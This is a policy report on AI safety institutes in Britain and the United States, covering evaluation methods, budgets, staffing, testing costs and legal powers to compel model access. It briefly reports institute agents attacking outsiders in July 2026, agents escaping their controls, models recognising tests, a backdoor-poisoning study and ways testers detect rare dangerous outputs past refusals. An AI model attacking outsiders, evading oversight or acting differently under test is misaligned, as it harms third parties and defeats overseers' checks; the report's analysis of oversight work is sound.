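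Studies that compare people with and without a model are the expensive part of evaluation science. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task with an internet search, and a study is testing whether a model raises this to 40%. By the usual statistical rules, the study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 290 in each if the model raises success only to 30%. A laboratory study of nearly 600 people is beyond most academic groups, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) could help, because researchers who use the same methods can compare their results and perhaps combine smaller studies.

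An institute could also answer Keller and colleagues' question about prediction more directly. Before each release, its staff could write down what they expect to happen, such as whether criminals will use the model for a certain kind of attack within six months, and check afterwards. Few outside bodies see both the private tests and the later reports from police and security agencies. After a few years the institute would know which tests had been useful as warnings.

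### Continuous evaluation as infrastructure

In their April 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), Sarma and colleagues want funders to treat continuous evaluation as "critical infrastructure", with lasting support instead of one-time grants, because contamination and saturation will eventually make any fixed set of tests uninformative. They would fund organisations that replace tests faster than anyone can game them and that use several kinds of test, which lose their usefulness at different rates.

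RSS wants people who improve evaluation methods, while Sarma and colleagues also want people who use those methods for ongoing monitoring. They argue that if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and monitoring will have to look more like financial trading, where analysts combine many imperfect signals as they arrive.

In the review, Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, most of the research they recommend will not matter because events will overtake it. They still recommend it, since building infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would do far less harm than neglecting infrastructure that turns out to be needed. They give no figures, but the reasoning is sound for a modest budget. It is a weaker reason to take people away from urgent tests, which matter most if the short forecasts are right. RAND also includes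 itself in its list of organisations that need sustained funding.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that better tests of models would not be enough. Its *Safety first?* (2024) draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations or on safety in other industries, and the researchers also reviewed the literature, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. They gave three reasons why testing a model cannot show that the products built on it are safe.

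Developers can game the tests, for instance by training a model on the questions or choosing the evaluations it does well on. They can also change a model after the test. Small alterations can override its safety features, so an institute might approve of one version while millions of people use another. Most fundamentally, safety depends on where and how people use a system, which a laboratory test leaves out.

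If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, testers can measure how often the summaries leave out an allergy. They can't learn from this whether tired doctors will stop reading the full notes, which may decide whether anyone gets hurt. Somebody has to study doctors in a hospital to find that out, with help from a regulator that knows how hospitals work. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the British institute to develop product tests with sector regulators, perhaps beginning with the AI tools that the government was trying out. It also wanted new legal powers for both the British institute and the regulators.

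Better science could reduce the first two problems. Secret questions make cheating harder, and testers can return to a product after release. Better science can't remove the third problem, but that problem applies more to some risks than to others. A person who wants to attack a computer network chooses the setting, the tools and the instructions. If a model can carry out the attack in a realistic test, there is good reason to worry about it, whatever its intended use. Tests of a model can therefore show a danger even though they can't show that a hospital product is safe.

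The Ada Lovelace Institute also supports evaluation science. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the institute's fuller study recommended investment in more robust evaluations, including research into how models work, and support for independent evaluators. Andrew Strait, the institute's associate director, called evaluations "worth investing in" as part of a broader set of tools. The disagreement is mostly about what to measure next. An AI safety institute that accepted the critique would put some of its methods staff into hospitals, schools and banks, and would need regulators willing to work with them.

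### Testing the next model, improving safeguards or responding to incidents

Others would put testing new models first. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* calls for an American agency dedicated to evaluating the latest frontier models and checking how well developers have reduced specific, realistic risks. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written when that institute was about a year old, treats it as obvious that the government should understand severe risks in models before their release. The newsletter warned that the Chinese company DeepSeek might soon publish a model that had catastrophic abilities and could not be withdrawn.

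The best argument for putting urgent testing first is that a timely but imperfect warning is more useful than a precise one that comes too late. British ministers warned businesses about Claude Mythos Preview within days of the UK institute's evaluation, and a year's work on methods would not have helped them that week. But a fault in a method affects every test that uses it. When the institute raised its limits on computing power, its estimates changed for the whole set of leading models, and no single extra test could have done that. Urgent testing should take priority for the few models that might be much more dangerous than their predecessors, but when a model closely resembles the last one, staff may learn more by checking the test than by running it again.

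The case for putting safeguards and alignment research first is simpler, since measuring a danger does not reduce it. The doubts about current safety techniques in the UK institute's letter to the prime minister may seem a reason to fund this research instead of measurement, but they are also about missing evidence. Researchers who invent a way to make models honest won't know whether it works unless they have a test that a merely cautious or clever model would fail. Remedies and tests therefore depend on each other, and an institute could ask the researchers on every alignment project it funds to include a test that other people can repeat.

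Incident response became more urgent after the testing incidents of summer 2026. Laboratory science can't replace people who can trace an agent's actions and warn its targets within the hour. A small emergency team has to be in place before an emergency, so creating one can't wait for the research. The team also gives researchers a record they otherwise lack of what went wrong outside the laboratory, which they can compare with what the tests predicted.

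### Delay and competitiveness

A harder objection to answer is that putting evaluation science first will become an excuse for delaying rules. AI tests may never mature because the models keep changing, and a company that dislikes a proposed law can always ask for more research. The delay would be the same even if every scientist involved acted in good faith.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), a policy article in *Science*, uses a distinction from the international scientific report on AI safety. Some harms are already happening, such as scams, sexual images made without consent and breaches of privacy. Other risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, have only partial evidence. Governments can act on the existing harms without any advance in evaluation. For the risks with partial evidence, the article recommends policies that speed up the production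 of evidence, so that disagreement among experts leads to more research instead of inaction. For instance, a rule that makes developers disclose their tests gives researchers material to study.

Another option, which Sarma and colleagues suggest, is for governments to plan for AI the way defence planners prepare for a war or a terrorist attack, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could set concrete triggers for reconsidering, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They would need figures like the one Anthropic already reports, the share of its research and development that AI leads, although a company may define "leads" differently from a government. Legislators can set a provisional threshold now and require a review when the measurements improve. An institute should say which decisions its present tests can support, so that nobody can use uncertainty about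 one rule to delay another.

Some governments worry that a focus on safety will make their companies less competitive. An institute that publishes flaws in its own country's models gives customers a reason to buy from abroad, and foreign companies may never submit their models to a similar test. Scarce specialists might also do more for the economy by building products. Neither side has measured these effects.

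This objection applies less to evaluation science than to the rest of an institute's work, because buyers need it too. GovCIO Media's *As agentic AI emerges, NIST rethinks how standards keep up* (2026) quotes Stevie Bergman, who leads applied research at CAISI, on helping organisations to work out which AI system suits them best. A hospital can't do that with scores that don't predict how a system will perform in hospitals. The drawback of winning support this way is that the research may not measure the risks that concern governments. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that the agency's new programme will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety. These may be good choices, but a minister can't use better measures of usefulness in genomics to find out whether a model deceives its operators. A government that puts evaluation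 science first also has to say which risks it wants the scientists to measure.

### How the UK institute and CAISI divide their effort

Neither institute publishes how many of its staff work on methods, so their agendas give only a rough comparison.

| Kind of work | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Before and after release | Three teams: frontier assessment, cyber, and chemistry and biology |
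| Evaluation methods | Open software, benchmarks and studies of its own tests | One team mainly on methods and real-world use; guidance on benchmarks, statistics and uplift |
| Safeguards and alignment | Its own research and grants | One team on the security of agents |
| Use in particular sectors | Little published | Healthcare, finance and education, among others |
| Incident response | Studying how to respond, with the National Cyber Security Centre | Published practices for developers |

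The AI Security Institute describes its work as testing leading systems, informing policymakers and advancing research into solutions. It does not list evaluation science separately, but the subject appears throughout its publications. In May and June 2026 the institute announced the new software, a benchmark for whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, a report on whether they will become harder to oversee, and an agreement with Australia's institute to work on best practices in evaluation. Its publications probably exaggerate its focus on methods, because staff can publish a method freely but must keep private much of what they find in an unreleased model.

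NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams. One of them, Applied Systems, is responsible for checking whether benchmarks are valid and for measuring AI in real use. The teams that test models for cyber, chemical and biological risks also work on better methods. This is close to the mix that the argument supports, in which some specialists work on methods and the rest learn from testing. None of the six teams was hiring when NIST updated the list on 30 September 2026.

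CAISI has many other duties. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, from measurement science to analysing global competition. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* counts nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations as involving CAISI's parent department, including those on security, research on controlling AI, and exports. The federation expects the department to have immense difficulty delivering them.

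CAISI still publishes guidance on methods but no longer publishes its test results, so its public work now resembles that of the measurement body NAIAC wanted. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the results no longer appear. Without them, outsiders can't check whether CAISI's own evaluations meet the standard it recommends to others.

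## How much money, staff and computing power does an institute need?

Advisers seldom name a sum. Those who want more evaluation science ask only for sufficient or steadier funding. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten is a shortage of money, but closing them would still cost money. For example, if companies had to supply safety evidence before each release, someone would have to be paid to read it.

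### What Britain has paid

In April 2023, ministers announced an "initial" £100 million for the taskforce. A 2024 CFG brief is inconsistent about how long this money was meant to last. In one place, it lists the £100 million as funding secured until 2030. Elsewhere, it describes more than £100 million of initial investment, plus a promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Later budgets fit the second description much better, since £100 million spread over seven years is only about £14 million a year.

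DSIT (2025), the science department that runs the institute, put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million for those four years came out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, so adding the two figures would count the £240 million twice.

According to a footnote in the department's plan, the £60 million a year is meant to "maintain current operations", but it may not be enough to do so. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a sixth less than the institute had that year. The department's overall research budget was to grow faster than inflation. The institute gets about 0.4% of the published allocations. The National Measurement System, which pays for the laboratories that keep Britain's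 units and measurements accurate, gets more than twice as much as the institute, and the Met Office gets about six times as much.

The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It did not state the period the money would cover. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. Over four years, the annual budget would be £90 million. Spending all the new money in one year would raise that year's budget to £180 million, which is possible in principle, but the institute would have trouble hiring enough people.

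The £120 million was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). Most of that money does not go to the institute. The package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls.

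### Budgets in other countries

The figures for other countries date from 2024, when CFG compared the new bodies. They show what governments were willing to pay at the start and may be a poor guide to current budgets.

| Body | Sum | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, then institute | £100m | From April 2023; accounts of the end differ | Unknown |
| UK institute | £66m | 2025/26 | £66m |
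| UK institute | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m |
| UK institute, additional | £120m | Not stated | £30m–£40m if spread over three or four years |
| US institute, now CAISI | $10m | 2024/25 | $10m |
| Canada | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | C$10m |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Set-up money, period unclear | Unknown |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | Set-up grant from 2022, period unclear | Unknown |
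| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea and Australia | No figure in the 2024 comparison | Unknown | Unknown |

The British institute's £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times what the American one started with. This uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the extra £120 million to $161 million. The American institute can call on the rest of NIST, which already employed measurement specialists, so the gap in expertise was probably smaller than the gap in funding.

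Some of these sums pay for quite different work. The EU AI Office tests models and also enforces a law, and the Commission moved the office's €46.5 million from existing budgets. Singapore's grant went to a research centre two years before that centre became the country's safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much of the grant was left. An annual figure for either sum would mean little because it would rely on a guess about how many years the money covers.

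How long the money lasts can matter as much as the amount. Canada's C$10 million a year is modest, but the institute could count on it for five years. Congress decides the American institute's budget every year, and in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was trying to get it larger and more stable funding. A researcher considering leaving a secure job will want to know whether the new one will still exist in two years. Annual funding also makes it risky to start a long laboratory study.

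An institute's duties can grow without a matching increase in its budget. If CAISI split its 2024 budget evenly among its seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it would have less than $600,000 for each and nothing left for testing models outside the plan.

### Staff, pay and hiring

The AI Security Institute said in an early description that it had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In May 2026, The Star put its total at roughly 100 employees. The institute has claimed at least 100 technical staff, not counting policy and operations staff. The two counts may treat secondees and contractors differently. The American institute had about a dozen people in October 2024.

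Salaries can't make up most of the British budget, because the institute has so few staff. It usually offers salaries of between £65,000 and £145,000. If all 100 employees earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million, and the employer's pension contributions would add at most £4.2 million. Together, these would take up less than a third of the £60 million budget. Even with twice as many people on the top rate, more than a third of the budget would remain for computing, laboratory work, paid testers and grants to outside researchers. In March 2025, for example, the UK government opened a £5 million programme of research grants under the institute.

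Civil service pay scales would normally rule out the higher salaries, so the AI Security Institute splits technical recruits' pay in two. It tells applicants that they would receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", both of which they can spend on anything. This lets ministers pay a machine-learning engineer more without raising the salary of everyone in the same grade. However, the employer's pension contribution, almost 29%, applies only to the base salary.

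Other governments could copy the allowance fairly easily, but the speed of British hiring may be harder to match because it depended on political support. CFG says the British institute was designed as a "startup within government", drawing on lessons from the pandemic. Within 81 days it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies and recruited Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. The American institute hired Paul Christiano 74 days into its own set-up. Neither institute could match what the companies pay their best researchers, but some people will accept less for work they think is important. The Star reports that one of the British institute's testers turned down a technology job in San Francisco to join the institute.

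Good staff also help an institute get access to models. Some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The evidence is anecdotal, but their explanation makes sense while access is voluntary, because a company gains little from giving an unreleased model to testers who won't find anything its own staff missed.

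Security vetting limits whom an institute can hire. The two lower levels of British clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten. An expert who has spent their career in California may therefore be unable to work on the most secret tests, whatever the salary. Not every role needs clearance, so an institute can hire foreigners for open research and keep a smaller cleared team for weapons-related tests. It then has to keep the cleared team in contact with the people who know most about the models.

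Turnover among researchers would be a good indicator of whether pay is high enough, but the clearest evidence of turnover is about leaders. Adam Beaumont, director of the British institute in December 2025, had joined only a few months earlier. Two other people signed the letter to the prime minister as directors in November 2026. CAISI had no permanent leader that month. A body that relies on companies' trust is set back each time they have to get to know a new director, although new leaders can bring skills it lacks.

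### Computing power, laboratories and free credits

An institute testing a closed model pays for the tokens it uses or gets them free under an agreement. To test an open-weight model, it has to rent or own chips to run the model. Research on safeguards can need many more chips, because staff may train a model repeatedly to see whether its behaviour changes.

A government doesn't have to buy all this hardware for the institute alone. Civil Service World reports that the spending plans that gave the British body its £240 million also included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the country's public computing facilities for AI research. Shared machines are cheaper if the institute needs them only some of the time. They are less suitable for work on a developer's unreleased model or secret tests related to biological weapons, which require isolated systems and secure rooms.

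Laboratories are expensive too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million, more than the institute's whole planned budget for 2026/27. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, so its cost is no guide to the price of testing whether a model can help a novice with an experiment. An institute can pay a university or an existing government laboratory to run occasional studies of that kind.

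OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The Treasury announced these credits alongside the institute's £120 million, but they go to the lab and don't add to the institute's funding. Credits are also worth less to a public body than the same amount of cash, because they can't pay for staff or equipment. The lab may receive less than £200 million, and that figure depends on the companies' own prices, which may be much higher than their cost of providing the service. Free credits for an institute would save it money on testing the donors' models, but it might not stay independent of them.

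### A worked budget for one set of tests

An example with invented figures shows how computing costs arise. Suppose an institute wants to compare 3 models on 300 tasks, running each model 10 times on each task. At $5 a run, the computing for these 9,000 runs costs $45,000.

The institute also wants to know how well people do, so it pays 3 experts to spend 8 hours on each task. They work 7,200 hours between them, which at $100 an hour costs $720,000, or 16 times as much as the computing. Each expert would need more than a year of full-time work to finish. By then the developers would probably have replaced all three models, so the institute would have to divide the tasks among a larger group.

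These totals leave out other human work. Someone has to write the tasks and check that each has a solution. If staff spend 10 minutes reading each transcript to look for cheating and broken tools, they need 1,500 hours, or $150,000 at the same hourly rate. Studies with members of the public can also be expensive. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute's research on AI and persuasion had more than 76,000 participants. If each were paid £3, a figure invented for illustration, the payments would total about £230,000.

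The institute could save money by having the experts attempt only a random 60 of the 300 tasks, which would cut their cost to $144,000 but make the comparison less precise. It can also reuse the experts' results when it tests later models on the same tasks, so it pays for the human comparison only once. A fourth model would add 3,000 runs, or $15,000 of computing.

On long agent tasks, tokens can cost more than experts' time. The $5 in the example buys 5 million tokens at $1 per million, which is little for a task that takes a person eight hours. The AI Security Institute found that agents need millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour and billions for work that takes a week, so the token bill grows much faster than the experts' hours.

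| Invented case | Expert hours per task | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Computing | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | 8 | 5 million | $5 | $45,000 | $720,000 |
| Larger token budget | 8 | 50 million | $50 | $450,000 | $720,000 |
| Week-long tasks | 40 | 1 billion | $1,000 | $9 million | $3.6 million |

With this number of runs and experts, computing costs more than the experts when a run costs more than $10 for every hour the task takes a person. That threshold is $80 a run for an eight-hour task and $400 for a forty-hour task. In the week-long case, each additional model adds $3 million, so reusing the experts' results no longer keeps the cost of testing down. An institute with a budget of $10 million a year could not run such tests often. It would have to use fewer tasks, repeat them less, or stop early when the result is clear.

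Institutes may reach that point soon. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend. At that rate, if leading models can complete eight-hour tasks today, their successors will complete forty-hour tasks in about a year. Cheaper tokens would offset part of the increase in testing costs. But a finance ministry that plans four years of level funding is assuming that token prices will fall about as fast as the tests grow.

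### Is more money worth it?

The growing cost of tests is a strong argument for a larger budget. In 2025, British ministers planned to fund that year's operations, and within twelve months they had promised more money. They have also given the institute more work on international standards, and its tests have needed closer supervision since the July incident.

The institute's results for 2025, as listed by Beaumont, include dozens of weaknesses found in work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, a study with Anthropic of how a small amount of corrupted training data can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and crisis exercises for government teams. It also helped the security company Grey Swan identify 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. A director's review of the year is bound to be flattering, and the 62,000 vulnerabilities may include many versions of the same attack. Even so,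 this is a lot of work on a budget of £66 million.

Supporters sometimes justify the institute's budget by AI's potential economic benefits, but neither ministers nor advisers have measured how far public testing leads firms to adopt AI. The Treasury cites an OECD estimate, reported by Koopman, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Even a tiny part of that gain would be worth many times the institute's budget, but the estimate doesn't show that the institute will produce any of it.

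Spending on tests can bring diminishing returns, particularly when the aim is greater precision. To halve the statistical uncertainty of a pass rate, testers need about four times as many tasks, so the second million spent on the same kind of test reduces uncertainty less than the first. Spending the money on something nobody has tested yet can be worth more. An institute that has already run hundreds of hacking puzzles may learn little from another hundred, yet have no good evidence on whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. When an institute requests more money, ministers could ask what it would drop without it.

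Britain's October package makes duplication a practical problem. If an agent escapes its limits and attacks a hospital's network, the incident could concern the institute, the new agentic unit, the infrastructure centre and the National Cyber Security Centre. Their official roles differ, since the institute tests models while the new unit will watch for agents already in use. This division is sensible because a research body shouldn't have to run an emergency service. But all four will want people who understand agents, and scarce skill would be wasted if four small teams built the same monitoring software. The government could avoid much of this duplication by naming one body to lead each kind of incident and letting the others use its tools. Institutes in different countries could share some costs in the same way.

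The shortage of people is the most serious objection, because money can make it worse. If the institute, the other new British bodies and the AI companies all compete for the same few hundred specialists, higher budgets may mostly raise salaries. The British institute currently advertises no open technical roles, which could mean it is full, between hiring rounds or still planning how to use the £120 million. CAISI wasn't hiring at the end of September either. So the number of approved posts may at times limit hiring as much as the number of willing applicants does.

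Outside researchers can also do some of the work. Beaumont reports that the institute's grant programmes attracted thousands of proposals. Many were probably weak, and judging them takes staff time, but plenty of people seem to want to work on these problems without becoming civil servants. Grant recipients also don't have to meet the residence rules, unless their work involves secrets.

A sudden increase is still hard to use well. DSIT reserves the right to move money from programmes that underspend to others, which could penalise an institute for refusing to hire mediocre people quickly. The department can also carry some funds over from one year to the next. An institute's main expense depends on when companies release models and when rare specialists become available, so being able to carry money over is worth more to it than a slightly larger budget that it has to spend by March.

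## Should an institute be able to compel access to AI models?

A larger budget doesn't help an institute test a model that the developer won't share. Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access to models. For 17 days in the autumn of 2026 it couldn't count on seeing new American models before release, because the White House had asked developers to hold them back. That year two parliamentary committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute called for new legal powers over AI. Any law on access would have to say what access means, since a developer could offer anything from a chat window to a copy of the model.

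### What each kind of access lets a tester learn

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access. Their paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Black-box access lets a tester only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word or the signals passing through its network. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the design, the training data and the developer's documentation.

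Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A black-box tester, who sees only the model's answers, would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Such rare failures are worth finding because an attacker with a thousand accounts could send that many requests with only 30 from each. A tester who can also see the scores the model gives to possible next words may need far fewer requests, because the model gives some small score to the opening words of a dangerous answer even when it refuses. An estimate based on these scores is rough, since a model can start to comply and then stop.

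Whether the safeguards are on often matters just as much. Testers need the finished product to measure the safeguards, and a version with the safeguards removed, like those OpenAI provided for GPT-5, to measure what the model can do.

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What users can get the product to do | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
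| A version without safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past them | How hard they are to get past |
| Word scores and internal signals | Rare failures; signs that the model recognises a test | How the developer trained the model |
| Permission to train the model further | What somebody with a stolen or downloaded copy could bring out | How likely anyone is to do so |
| Internal documents and interviews | What the company already knows and how its staff use the model | Anything the company never recorded or noticed |
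| Weights, code and training data | Almost any technical test, without the developer watching | How the public will use the model |

Deeper access creates more security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists after it should have ended. A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Limited access has risks too, because a tester who only sends queries may still find a way past the safeguards and let that method leak.

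Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security rules, such as giving testers only what a particular test needs, ending access on a fixed date and planning as if somebody will break in. They divide responsibility for these measures between the developer and the evaluator. Google supported the project, and the paper covers private evaluators of closed models, so a government can't simply adopt its conclusions. State testers can offer vetted staff and secure rooms, but a government office that held several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. After the UK institute's own agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, a developer could also reasonably ask how well the institute would protect a copy of its model.

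Testers could instead work at the company, so that the weights stay where they are. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, suggested in November that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript published by Byrne. But the company might see the tests, which is a problem if the questions contain secret information about weapons. A sealed computer that neither side can read alone might work better for those tests, though someone would have to build one that both sides trust.

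### What voluntary agreements have delivered

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. Britain relied at first on pledges companies made around the Bletchley summit. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reports that a Commons committee found the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

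Access then improved, but the US government later caused another serious interruption. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already made Mythos 5.1 available to a group of American organisations but not to the institute.

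Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the White House's request became public. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a report of 11 October that the White House had dropped its request. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

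Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. Although the interruption lasted only 17 days, the models launched in September were on sale throughout it, so nothing the institute learned from them afterwards could affect their release.

Companies still have good reasons to cooperate. They get free work from skilled testers, some of whom know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know, and they can fix flaws before criminals find them. Cooperation also makes a new law seem less necessary, although the threat of a law weakens if years pass without one. These reasons are strongest when a test is cheap and unlikely to delay anything. They are much weaker when the result might postpone a valuable launch, which is when a government most needs access.

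Voluntary access can also leave a company with some control over what the public learns. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Liam Byrne told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are legitimate, because a test report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just suited the company. A law on access could let the institute decide what to redact after hearing the company's objections.

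### The proposals for legal powers

*Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, credits voluntary cooperation with making the UK institute's work possible. But it points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee on 13 October why they left over safety, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from the institute last.

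Three of the ten gaps it lists concern access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Filling each gap would achieve something different. Suppose a developer says its new model can't help a beginner break into a company's network. With a right of access, the institute could test the model itself. An independent verifier could examine how the developer reached its conclusion, including any tests it chose not to publish. If both found the developer was wrong and it still planned to launch the model, only a power to halt deployment would prevent the release.

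Access would be useful even without the power to stop a release. For example, ministers did not need authority over Anthropic to warn businesses about Claude Mythos Preview. A power to stop releases would be much less useful without access, because the government would have to rely on the company's own account of the danger. This is a good reason to legislate for access first if Parliament can agree on only one of the two.

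To close two of the other gaps, the committee wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models. It also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, which a right of access that began at launch would not cover.

The committee does not expect powers over individual models to be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would put more of the work on companies, which would have to take precautions without waiting for the institute to find a fault. The committee also says that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

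In July the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated British regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when somebody identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It thinks the UK institute has world-class technical capacity but is "disconnected from regulatory action". In 2024 Ada Lovelace wanted new legal powers for the UK institute and existing regulators. The 2026 proposal instead gives the powers over frontier models to a new body, which could find dangers and act on them without the company's consent.

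In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses of Parliament, asked for something broader. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes its proposal as an oversight body with enforcement powers that would regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, as well as testing before products reach the market. Such a body would help someone rejected by a faulty hiring system. But it would also oversee thousands of products, and it might give the few most powerful models less attention than a specialist regulator would.

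*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the newsletter writer oliritchie, disputes the view that the UK institute already gives enough protection, because the institute can urge a developer to reduce a risk but can't require it to. The possible remedies range from better safeguards to limits on who may use a model and, for some models, a ban on building them, and each would need a body with legal authority.

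Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help create a market of private testing firms. It would develop its Inspect software into a common standard and set requirements for firms that test models used in critical infrastructure, which the national accreditation service could then certify. The institute would also research neglected subjects, such as how to trace what AI agents have done. This work would be useful whatever happens to access, but it only partly replaces early testing. Private firms also need the developer's permission, and Hurel and colleagues found that developers already restrict these firms' access out of security concerns.

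### The law in Britain, the United States and the European Union

British ministers began seeking new powers before the Commons committee reported. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. A week later it tabled an amendment, whose aim Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes modestly as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry.

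In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the clause, Smith (2026) interprets it much more broadly. According to Smith, the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The powers would extend to foreign developers as "critical suppliers". If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the law could cover both the model and its developer.

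The two accounts are compatible, because a clause with a modest purpose can still grant wide powers. As Smith describes it, however, the power depends on an essential service using the model. It may therefore work well for a model that a power company already runs but badly for one that nobody outside the developer has seen, which would leave much of the access gap open. The government would also hold the power itself, and would still have to decide whether the institute or someone else should do the testing.

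Smith also complains that Parliament had little time to examine such a large power, since ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments. The complaint is fair, even though MPs got another look at the bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month. Even after it becomes law, developers won't know exactly what they have to do until ministers write the regulations.

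In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 makes it voluntary for developers to give the government previews of new models. In practice, the government has more influence than "voluntary" suggests. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that the administration asked OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6 and was telling developers which organisations could have their newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, saw power shifting from the companies to the government.

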